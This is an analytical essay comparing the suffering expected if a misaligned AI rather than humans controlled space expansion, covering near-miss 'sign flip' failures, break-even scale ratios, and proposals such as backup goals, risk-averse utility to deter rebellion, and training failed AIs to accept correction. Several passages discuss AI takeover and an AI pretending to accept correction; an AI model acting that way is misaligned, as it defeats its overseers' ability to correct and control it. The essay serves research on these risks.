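Reducing Suffering describes two examples. In "SignFlip", an AI contains a perfect description of human values, but a sign error leads it to make the world as bad as possible by those values. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but it builds slightly abnormal brains that suffer from severe mental illness. The second example is more realistic and would produce a much lower density of suffering, because the suffering is a side effect.

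Even an unlikely sign flip could matter. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching an AI to care about suffering could at best remove that millionth. If doing so also created more than a one-in-a-million chance of a sign flip that produced the maximum, expected suffering would rise. The essay doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall, and it notes that error-correcting memory and independent checks by several teams could make such errors less likely.

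The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to align AI, because the result would be something like a paperclip maximizer. It is also zero if alignment succeeds perfectly. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more alignment research could raise or lower it, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

Gloor thinks most flawed attempts at alignment would lead to about as much suffering as a typical misaligned AI, and a small fraction would lead to far more. Gloor still thinks alignment research probably reduces suffering overall. Gloor expects it to be roughly neutral or slightly beneficial if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and very beneficial if they work hard to avoid them. They could do this by building AIs that people can still correct after switching them on, and by not trying to give early systems a full description of human values.

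Reducing Suffering expresses less confidence that near misses are the worst kind of failure. An AI that had learned most human values might avoid creating the most extreme agony, such as that of being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate it whenever that was useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what sentience is and create much less of it than humans would.

Near misses could still account for most of the expected suffering from misaligned AI even if they were rare. If one misaligned AI in a hundred were a near miss that caused a hundred times as much suffering as a typical one, near misses would account for about half of it. An estimate for "a typical rogue AI", like Tomasik's, would leave out that half.

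### Whether human concern would reduce suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think space colonization guided by human values would be better than colonization by an AI with arbitrary values according to nearly all moral views, including those focused on suffering. They distinguish future agents who want what we would want on reflection, agents who want the opposite, and agents whose goals are unrelated to ours. A misaligned AI would probably be of the last kind, indifferent to the digital minds it used as tools. Humans would probably care at least a little about those minds, and even that could do a lot of good if making their lives pleasant takes few resources.

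The harm from the AI's indifference would depend on how tools feel when nobody attends to their welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made animals' pain stronger than their pleasure, and that designed minds need not inherit this imbalance. If such tools typically felt nothing, or felt mildly content, indifference would do much less harm.

They also expect humans to deliberately create many more happy minds than miserable ones. On an upside-focused view, this could make human colonization very good. Happy minds don't offset miserable ones in a count of suffering, but they do lower the average suffering per unit of computation, because they use computation without suffering.

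The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni replied that Brauner and Grosse-Holz are too optimistic about human concern. They assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones. DiGiovanni thinks the highest justifiable ratio is 10, because civilizations that spread tend to favour creating more life, which produces more suffering even when nobody intends it. With a ratio of 10, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate of the suffering humans would relieve elsewhere in the universe no longer exceeds the suffering humans would add. DiGiovanni also cites factory farming as evidence that powerful beings will treat powerless ones badly for a small convenience.

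DiGiovanni concludes, very tentatively, that misaligned AIs would cause slightly less suffering than humans. Even if they would cause more, human survival might not reduce expected suffering, because a misaligned AI, like Tomasik's aliens, might never spread. If a misaligned AI had an 80% chance of expanding after humans died out, its expansion would have to cause more than 1.25 times as much suffering as human colonization for human survival to reduce expected suffering. That ratio compares total suffering, so it depends on the scale of expansion as well as on suffering per unit of computation.

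### Whether misaligned AIs would create less consciousness

Barnett rejects the common view that a misaligned AI would fill space with unconscious machines. If octopuses are conscious, consciousness evolved separately in them and in humans, since their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived over 530 million years ago. Consciousness may therefore arise in most sophisticated minds. In addition, developers train AIs largely on human writing, so even misaligned AIs may share many human ideas about what is valuable.

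Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings to get something from them, such as meat, rather than for the beings' own sake. Barnett therefore expects the number of conscious AIs to depend mainly on whether conscious designs are more efficient at producing what people want. Efficient designs would be much the same whether humans or misaligned AIs were in charge.

Barnett wrote about how much good each controller would create, but the argument also applies to suffering. If human and AI controllers use the same worker programs, they will cause similar amounts of suffering per unit of computation, at least in the computation used for work. One reader suggested that minds intelligent enough to foresee consequences wouldn't need pain to motivate them, though fear and stress might still be useful. A human-directed civilization would then need to be unusually concerned for its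 workers to do better than an AI.

A critic objected that programs designed to be happy could contain far more value than programs that happen to be conscious while running a factory. If so, the comparison between controllers depends mainly on which one would set out to create good lives. The same argument applies to deliberate cruelty. If programs designed to suffer contained a thousand times as much suffering per unit of computation as ordinary ones, using a thousandth of all computation for them would roughly double total suffering. Sadists and sign flips (errors that reverse an AI's goals) would then matter more than differences in how worker programs are designed.

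Another critic used a model to explain why human control might help anyone with a particular moral concern. Suppose there are a million possible values, and humanity acts on a thousand of them equally, including yours. Your value then gets a thousandth of the weight. An AI whose values were randomly selected from the million would give it a millionth on average. On this model, concern about suffering would get a thousand times less weight on average under a misaligned AI than under human control. But the model assumes that AI values are random, which Barnett disputes because of how developers train AIs. It also gives every human value equal influence, so it leaves out the human goals that lead to more suffering.

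### How much weight the judgements can bear

Most of these estimates come from people who read and advise one another. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thank Tomasik and Gloor for comments on their manuscript, Reducing Suffering credits discussions with Gloor, and DiGiovanni refers readers to Tomasik's essay when judging misaligned AI. Where these writers agree, they may partly be repeating one another, and nobody has tested any of their estimates. Their lists of possible causes are more useful than their numbers, because a reader can check whether a cause makes sense without trusting the person who proposed it.

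A wider survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), also found no consensus. It surveyed 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent put the chance that digital minds (computer systems capable of experience) are possible at 90%. Fifty-two respondents also rated the overall welfare they expected for all digital minds ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median rating was 5 and the mean was 4.4, and 20% expected welfare to be negative on balance. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

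The question did not separate human control from AI takeover, and a positive balance can include a great deal of suffering. Someone who answered 6 could still expect a suffering minority large enough to meet Sotala and Gloor's definition of a suffering risk.

The survey's respondents also disagreed about what share of digital minds people would create intentionally. The median estimate was 37%, but many answers were near 0% or 100%. Barnett's argument that both controllers would have similar densities is stronger if nearly all digital minds are by-products of useful work, while differences in the controllers' values matter more if most are created intentionally.

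If no computer can be conscious, the suffering density of computation is zero under both controllers. The 10% doubt about whether digital minds are possible therefore lowers both expected totals by the same proportion and doesn't change which is larger. Doubts about which designs can be conscious could change the comparison. Caviola and Saad's respondents considered brain simulations the kind of program most likely to be capable of experience. If only brain simulations could suffer, ordinary worker programs would add nothing to either total, but much of the suffering expected under humans and near-miss AIs would remain, because they have the most reason to simulate human-like brains.

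## How expansion scale changes the comparison of total suffering

Most versions of Tomasik's figures put suffering under a misaligned AI and under human control within a factor of two of each other. The possible scales of expansion differ far more, since a human-directed civilization might stop at one galaxy or expand to 20 billion. Even a modest difference in scale could therefore reverse a ranking based on suffering density alone.

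### An Earth-bound future and an astronomical one

Gloor contrasts two imaginary futures. In "business as usual", life on Earth continues as it is now, with extreme poverty, factory farms and wild animals that mostly die young, but nothing spreads into space. In "astronomical suffering", expansion creates an enormous population in which 90% of minds suffer moderately and 10% suffer severely or unbearably. For the sake of argument, Gloor gives each future a 10% chance. Shifting one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual would then prevent much more suffering than turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise.

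The astronomical future doesn't have to be very large for this to hold. If Earth's suffering under business as usual counts as one unit, the first project prevents an expected 0.1 units. The second prevents an expected 0.01 × (A − 1) units, where A is the suffering in the astronomical future. The second project prevents more expected suffering whenever A is more than 11, so a dozen planets with as much suffering as Earth would be enough.

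A civilization spread over billions of galaxies could contain far more suffering than a single planet, even if nearly all its minds were happy. Suppose that all ten billion people on a future Earth lived in constant misery. If ten billion biological people lived around each of 10²¹ stars, the total population would be 10³¹, and one miserable person in 10²¹ would match the misery on Earth. With Bostrom's 10²⁵ simulated minds around each star, one in 10³⁶ would be enough. If one in a trillion trillion of those simulated minds were miserable, they would outnumber the people on that Earth by a trillion to one.

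A civilization that stayed on Earth could still have a large population if it filled the planet with computers. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. At the efficiency Bostrom assumes, that energy could run about 4.5 quadrillion simulated minds, more than half a million times today's human population. Gloor notes that this would still be tiny compared with the population that computers around every reachable star could support.

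### The break-even scale ratio

A controller's total suffering is the computation it runs multiplied by its suffering density. The break-even scale ratio is therefore

**computation under the misaligned AI ÷ computation under humans = human suffering density ÷ misaligned suffering density.**

If Tomasik's totals describe equal amounts of computation, their ratio is also the ratio of the densities. The human-inspired total is 228.2 and the misaligned total is 210, so the misaligned future is worse once the AI runs more than 1.09 times as much computation as the human-inspired future (228.2 ÷ 210). Leaving out the entries for enlarging the universe raises this threshold to 1.44 (158.2 ÷ 110). The table shows how other changes to the figures affect the threshold.

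| Version of the figures | Misaligned AI | Human-inspired AI | Break-even scale ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 210 | 228.2 | 1.09 |
| Minds simulated for their own sake cause 80 units, not 100 | 210 | 208.2 | 0.99 |
| No enlarging of the universe | 110 | 158.2 | 1.44 |
| No enlarging of the universe and no unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | 110 | 208.2 | 1.89 |
| Misaligned AI is a minimizer that shrinks the universe | 60 | 228.2 | 3.80 |
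| One misaligned AI in 100 is a near miss, 100 times as bad as the rest | 417.9 | 228.2 | 0.55 |

A ratio below 1 means that the misaligned AI would cause more suffering even if it ran somewhat less computation. All the ratios are small compared with the possible differences in scale. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, an AI that expanded 3% farther than humans in every direction would capture 9% more space, and one that expanded 13% farther would capture 44% more.

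The totals may not describe equal amounts of computation. If the human list assumed twice as much as the AI's, adjusting for the difference would lower the ratio from 1.44 to 0.72. In the essay that gives these figures, Tomasik writes that a first guess may favour a human-inspired AI, although the entries add up slightly the other way.

The calculation also assumes that every kind of suffering grows in proportion to computation. Suffering caused by research might not, because an AI that has worked out how often aliens evolve doesn't need to repeat the work in each new galaxy. Suppose that, in the version without enlarging the universe, the AI's research caused 80 units of suffering at any scale and only the remaining 30 units grew with its computation. The AI would then have to run 2.6 times as much computation as the humans to match their 158.2 units.

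### Different chances of expanding and different uses of stars

The controllers may also differ in how likely they are to expand and in how much of what they capture they use for computing. Both factors change the number of stars the AI must capture to break even:

**stars captured by AI ÷ stars captured by humans = break-even scale ratio × (human probability × human computing share) ÷ (AI probability × AI computing share).**

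The probabilities and shares in the next table are invented. The last two columns show how many stars the AI would have to capture for each star the humans captured, if both expanded.

| Probability of expansion (AI / humans) | Computing share (AI / humans) | Stars needed, all entries | Stars needed, no enlarging of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 1.09 | 1.44 |
| 90% / 50% | Equal | 0.60 | 0.80 |
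| 50% / 90% | Equal | 1.96 | 2.59 |
| Equal | 10% / 90% | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| 90% / 50% | 10% / 90% | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Equal | 0.0003% / 100% | 360,000 | 480,000 |

The AI in the final row keeps one Earth mass of computers for every solar mass of inert products. If it took everything within reach, it would cause less suffering than humans who stopped 326 million light-years from Earth, but more than humans who stayed in the Milky Way. The AIs in the other rows would cause more suffering than either group of humans.

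If humans also captured every available star, the AI couldn't capture more than they did. It would then cause more expected suffering only in the second case in the table, because it would be more likely to expand. Scale is therefore a strong reason to expect more suffering under a misaligned AI only if humans would stop early and the AI would use a reasonable share of its territory for computing.

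### Ratios, differences and the empty future

If both controllers reach the same physical limit and use the same computing share, scale does not change the ratio between the suffering they cause. In the figures that exclude enlarging the universe, the AI causes 70% as much suffering as the humans, whether each holds one galaxy or 20 billion.

The difference between the two totals grows with scale. If those figures described a single galaxy, the human total would be 48.2 units higher. Across 20 billion galaxies, it would be 964 billion units higher. A small improvement in how a civilization treats its minds therefore becomes more valuable as the civilization grows, even when it doesn't change which controller produces more suffering.

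Compared with the empty future, all the suffering under human or AI control is additional. Someone who thinks human expansion would cause half as much suffering as AI expansion might prefer human control but still expect either to cause an astronomical amount. A cosmic civilization of any scale would match the empty future only if its suffering density were zero.

Gloor estimates that 80–93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would delay space expansion rather than leave the future empty, because enough people would survive to rebuild. A delay of thousands of years would have almost no effect on the number of galaxies eventually settled, although the society that rebuilt might treat its minds better or worse than ours would.

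Other civilizations might also fill the space that Earth left empty. Tomasik extends the example in which expansion under human values causes 0.5 units of suffering and alien expansion causes one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rogue AI takes control of any expanding civilization, on Earth or elsewhere, and that it causes H units. Expansion from Earth then reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise arrive is greater than

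(H + 0.5) ÷ (H + 1).

If rogue AIs cause ten times as much suffering as aliens, perhaps because they capture more stars, the threshold rises from 75% to 95%. As H grows, the main advantage of not expanding becomes the chance that nobody else will come, so expansion reduces suffering only if somebody else almost certainly would come.

### When compassionate actors expand less

A correlation between computation and suffering density adds a term to the expected total. With N for computation and d for suffering density, the formula is

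**E[Nd] = E[N]E[d] + Cov(N, d).**

E means the expected value, and the covariance, Cov(N, d), is positive if larger civilizations tend to have higher suffering densities.

Suppose a human-directed civilization is equally likely to be compassionate or indifferent. A compassionate one would run 2 billion galaxies' worth of computation, at a suffering density of 1 unit per galaxy's worth. An indifferent one would run 18 billion galaxies' worth, at a density of 9. The compassionate civilization would cause 2 billion units of suffering and the indifferent one 162 billion, so the expected total is 82 billion. Multiplying the average scale (10 billion) by the average density (5) gives only 50 billion, because it omits the covariance between scale and density, which is 32 billion.

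An error of this size could reverse the comparison. If a misaligned AI would run 10 billion galaxies' worth of computation, with 6 units of suffering per galaxy's worth, it would cause 60 billion units. The expected total under human control is over a third higher, even though multiplying average scale by average density makes human control look better.

The covariance would be negative if compassionate people expanded more. If the compassionate civilization ran 18 billion galaxies' worth of computation and the indifferent one ran 2 billion, each would cause 18 billion units of suffering. The average computation and density would be the same as before, but expected suffering would fall from 82 billion units to 18 billion.

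It is unclear which pattern is more likely. Buhler argues that concern about suffering is a handicap in a race, which supports the first. One AI safety researcher expects something closer to the second, because people who don't reflect on their values probably won't care much about using vast amounts of intergalactic resources. On that view, more than half of the resources under human control would go to projects that people chose after careful, altruistic reflection. But such reflection might lead people to create large numbers of happy minds without paying enough attention to suffering, so more reflection might not lower the density of suffering.

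The correlation also matters to the argument that human survival keeps options open, since our descendants can decide not to expand if they discover that expansion is bad. Gloor replies that people wise and compassionate enough to do this would already have avoided most bad outcomes. In the example with a positive covariance, expected suffering would fall only from 82 billion units to 81 billion if the compassionate civilization decided not to expand at all. The option to stop would be worth much more if indifferent people were also likely to use it.

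### How an upside-focused view ranks the same futures

Gloor adds three futures to the comparison: a paradise confined to Earth, a paradise spread across many galaxies, and a cosmic civilization in which 1% of minds live in constant misery. The table ranks these and the empty future, assuming that life on Earth today is good on balance. The suffering-focused column ranks them only by the amount of suffering.

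| Future | Upside-focused rank | Suffering-focused rank |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless paradise across many galaxies | 1 | Joint 1 |
| Happy cosmic civilization with 1% in misery | 2 | 5 |
| Flawless paradise on Earth | 3 | Joint 1 |
| Business as usual on Earth | 4 | 4 |
| Empty future | 5 | Joint 1 |
| Astronomical suffering | 6 | 6 |

The two views disagree most about the happy civilization with a miserable minority. It has 99 happy minds for each miserable one, so if happiness and suffering are equally intense, expanding it to more galaxies makes things better on any view that gives suffering less than 99 times the weight of happiness, and worse on any view that gives it more. Gloor estimates that a view becomes suffering-focused in practice when it weighs extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as the greatest happiness.

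People on both sides can therefore agree on every physical and psychological fact and still disagree about expansion. Their disagreement matters more as expansion reaches more galaxies. Gloor also expects a near-perfect cosmic future to be about 40 times less likely than expansion that produces much less happiness. This is a personal estimate, and more optimistic people would expect expansion to produce more happiness.

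An upside-focused person might prefer human control even if it caused more total suffering than a misaligned AI, as long as it created many more happy lives. The same person might prefer a misaligned AI's civilization to an empty universe if some of its minds had good lives. People who count only suffering would rank both human control and misaligned AI below an empty universe, though they might disagree about which of the two was worse.

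### Bounded views of value

Some people think that the badness of a future has an upper limit. For example, it might be

**badness = 1 − e^(−S/k),**

where S is the total suffering and k determines how quickly badness approaches its limit of 1. A galaxy of misery could then be almost as bad as a billion such galaxies.

An upper limit that badness approaches but never reaches doesn't change which of two certain outcomes is worse, because more suffering is still always worse. The break-even scale ratio therefore stays the same if we know what each controller would do, but it can change if we don't. Suppose a misaligned AI would certainly cause 10k of suffering, while a human-directed civilization would have a 10% chance of causing 1,000k and would otherwise cause none. Expected suffering is ten times as high under the humans, but expected badness is 0.1 under the humans and more than 0.99 under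 the AI. On this view, the probability that each controller causes a great deal of suffering matters more than the exact amount.

A limit on badness is also hard to accept because, once torture in one galaxy has brought badness close to the limit, spreading it to a billion more galaxies hardly makes the outcome worse. Gloor raises a related problem for people who think a paradise on Earth would be almost as good as one across many galaxies. If they also think a dystopia across many galaxies would be far worse than one on Earth, their view becomes suffering-focused. To avoid this, they have to limit the badness of the dystopia too.

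### Views that judge proportions

On another view, we should judge a future by the share of its minds that suffer, or by the average welfare of all its minds. A civilization with 1% of its minds in misery would then be equally bad whether it spanned one galaxy or 20 billion, and the controller whose civilization had less suffering per mind would be better no matter how many stars it took.

Averages can be misleading too. If everyone alive suffered at a level of 10, adding a billion people who suffered at a level of 9 would lower the average without helping anyone. Adding happy people would also lower it without helping those already suffering. These examples are strong reasons for a suffering-focused person to count totals, but someone who cares about the character of a whole civilization may still prefer proportions.

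On such a view, Tomasik's figures would slightly favour the misaligned AI at equal computation. But they give suffering per unit of computation, not the share of minds that suffer. A controller that uses most of its computation for programs that feel nothing could have low suffering per unit of computation even if all its conscious minds were miserable.

### Very small probabilities

Multiplying by billions of galaxies can make an extremely unlikely event look more important than anything on Earth. Some people conclude that we should ignore probabilities below a certain level, such as one in a million.

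A rule that ignores tiny probabilities would leave the break-even calculation mostly unchanged, because the calculation doesn't depend on them. A misaligned AI may well be likely to expand after taking power, and the median specialist in Caviola and Saad's survey put the chance that digital minds are possible at 90%. The rule would mainly exclude cases like a sign flip, if they were unlikely enough. It would also have to specify how to group risks. If cosmic suffering could occur in a million independent ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. Gloor points out that people tend to underestimate the combined probability of many possibilities.

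The chance that one person's work changes the outcome is a different small probability. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* compares work on AI risk with campaigning in an American election. People may doubt that a campaigner will swing the result or that the candidates differ enough, but they don't dismiss campaigning merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. The essay suggests that work on AI risk is unlikely to have a much lower chance of success than campaigning.

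This is a good reply if the chances are similar. It is less convincing when a project's chance of success is extremely small and only the number of galaxies makes it look worthwhile. The number of voters limits what is at stake in an election, but an estimate of cosmic stakes can be large enough to offset almost any reduction in probability. Someone can reasonably accept the election comparison and still refuse to act on a one-in-10³⁰ chance.

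### The value of alignment work

Successful alignment would replace a misaligned AI with a human-directed civilization. Using the figures that exclude enlarging the universe, this would increase suffering from 110 units to 158.2 if both ran the same amount of computation. If the humans ran half as much, it would reduce suffering to 79.1. Suffering would be equal in the two cases if the humans ran about 70% as much computation as the AI. A suffering-focused person who is unsure whether alignment would reduce suffering therefore needs to know how far humans would expand, as well as how they would treat digital minds.

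Lowering suffering density may be much easier than persuading people to expand less. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, suggests that an AI devoted to happy simulations could perhaps prevent most of the suffering among its workers and in its research by giving up no more than 15% of the simulations. Shrinking the whole civilization to remove 80% of the suffering would also remove 80% of the happy minds, so upside-focused people would have much stronger reasons to oppose it.

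Avoiding the worst failures could also matter more than small differences in scale. In the example where one misaligned AI in 100 is a near miss that causes 100 times as much suffering, halving the number of near misses would reduce the expected suffering from misaligned AI by a quarter. Gloor notes that suffering-focused people would want to keep reducing such risks even after they became very unlikely, while upside-focused people might turn to other parts of alignment sooner.

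Suffering-focused people also have more reason to work on AI than on other threats to human survival. Tomasik prefers work on the safety of advanced AI to work on preventing extinction by nanotechnology or engineered diseases, because an advanced AI could colonize space and those other threats would not. Gloor thinks that preventing other kinds of extinction is unpromising from a suffering-focused perspective, but that people with this perspective should not make extinction more likely. Cooperation with others and duties to people now alive both count against doing so, and far more people would support some other ways to reduce suffering.

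### Making a failed AI less expansive

If alignment might fail, developers could try to make the resulting AI less harmful. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* describes this as a complement to ordinary alignment research. Gloor proposes giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check, though it is difficult to design a check that switches goals at the right time. In early research, developers could also use "dummy goals", which would be easy to program and useful for testing intelligence, but would lead to a tolerable outcome if the AI unexpectedly became very powerful. This would need the cooperation of researchers who may think such an accident is very unlikely. Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, explores whether training could improve the properties of AIs that remain misaligned, including how they value extra resources and whether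 they are spiteful.

A 2025 analysis makes a case for stopping a misaligned AI from expanding into space. It builds on an estimate that other civilizations would take 84% of humanity's share of space. The analysis values expansion by an aligned AI at 1 and by a misaligned AI at 0, and assumes that if nothing from Earth expands, other civilizations will recover 75% of the average value of expansion from Earth. In its more optimistic scenario, alignment has a 50% chance of success and a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of expanding, so two thirds of expanding AIs are aligned. Leaving space to others is then worth 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. Stopping a misaligned AI from expanding would therefore be half as valuable as aligning it, but would be worth nothing if no other civilization ever reached that space.

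A suffering-focused person has to count the suffering those other civilizations would cause. If they took 84% of the galaxies the AI would have taken, and used them with the same computing share and suffering density, stopping the AI would prevent 16% of the suffering. If their suffering density were half the AI's, it would prevent 58%. Other civilizations therefore strengthen the upside-focused case for stopping the AI but weaken the suffering-focused case.

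Some failed AIs might never expand anyway. According to the same analysis, AIs may learn the intellectual skills to destroy humanity before they can do the manual work needed to keep themselves running. To stop more capable AIs from expanding, the analysis suggests training every AI from the start towards the values developers would want a failed one to have. If the AI accepted correction, developers could later give it the values they wanted for a successful future. This requires developers to have some control over an AI's values even when alignment fails, and to be sure that the AI is not pretending to accept correction.

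*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. In the paper's main example, its utility from wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

If rebellion had a 50% chance of success and the AI thought humans were 51% likely to pay it as promised, an offer of about $394 would be enough to make it cooperate. The proposal could therefore reduce the probability of a takeover. But it doesn't apply to an AI that is almost certain to succeed, and it isn't designed to limit expansion afterwards. An AI with this utility function would get more than 99.99% of the maximum from its first $1,000, but another galaxy would still have a tiny value, so the AI would need a reason not to take it.

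AIs that are easy to satisfy could run more computation than maximizers. Gloor compares a paperclip maximizer with a "paperclip protector", which cares only about keeping one paperclip safe. The maximizer has a reason to limit planning and research because these use resources that could become paperclips. The protector has almost nothing else to do with its resources, so it could use them for defence, simulations and checking for threats. An AI that cared only about its own reward signal might behave the same way.

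If a maximizer used only three millionths of its matter for computing, a protector that had 1% as many galaxies and used half of their matter for computing would run almost 1,700 times as much computation. Gloor therefore recommends steering AI failures away from protectors, although protectors may be easier to make agreements with. Developers who want a failed AI to cause less suffering should try to limit its computation, not just its territory or its need for resources.

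On Tomasik's figures, a failed AI that was a minimizer could run 3.8 times as much computation as a human-directed civilization before it caused more suffering. But the minimizer causes less suffering than other misaligned AIs only because of the entry for changing physics. Without that entry, both kinds cause 110 units of suffering, and a minimizer would cause less only if it ran less computation or ran programs that involved less suffering.
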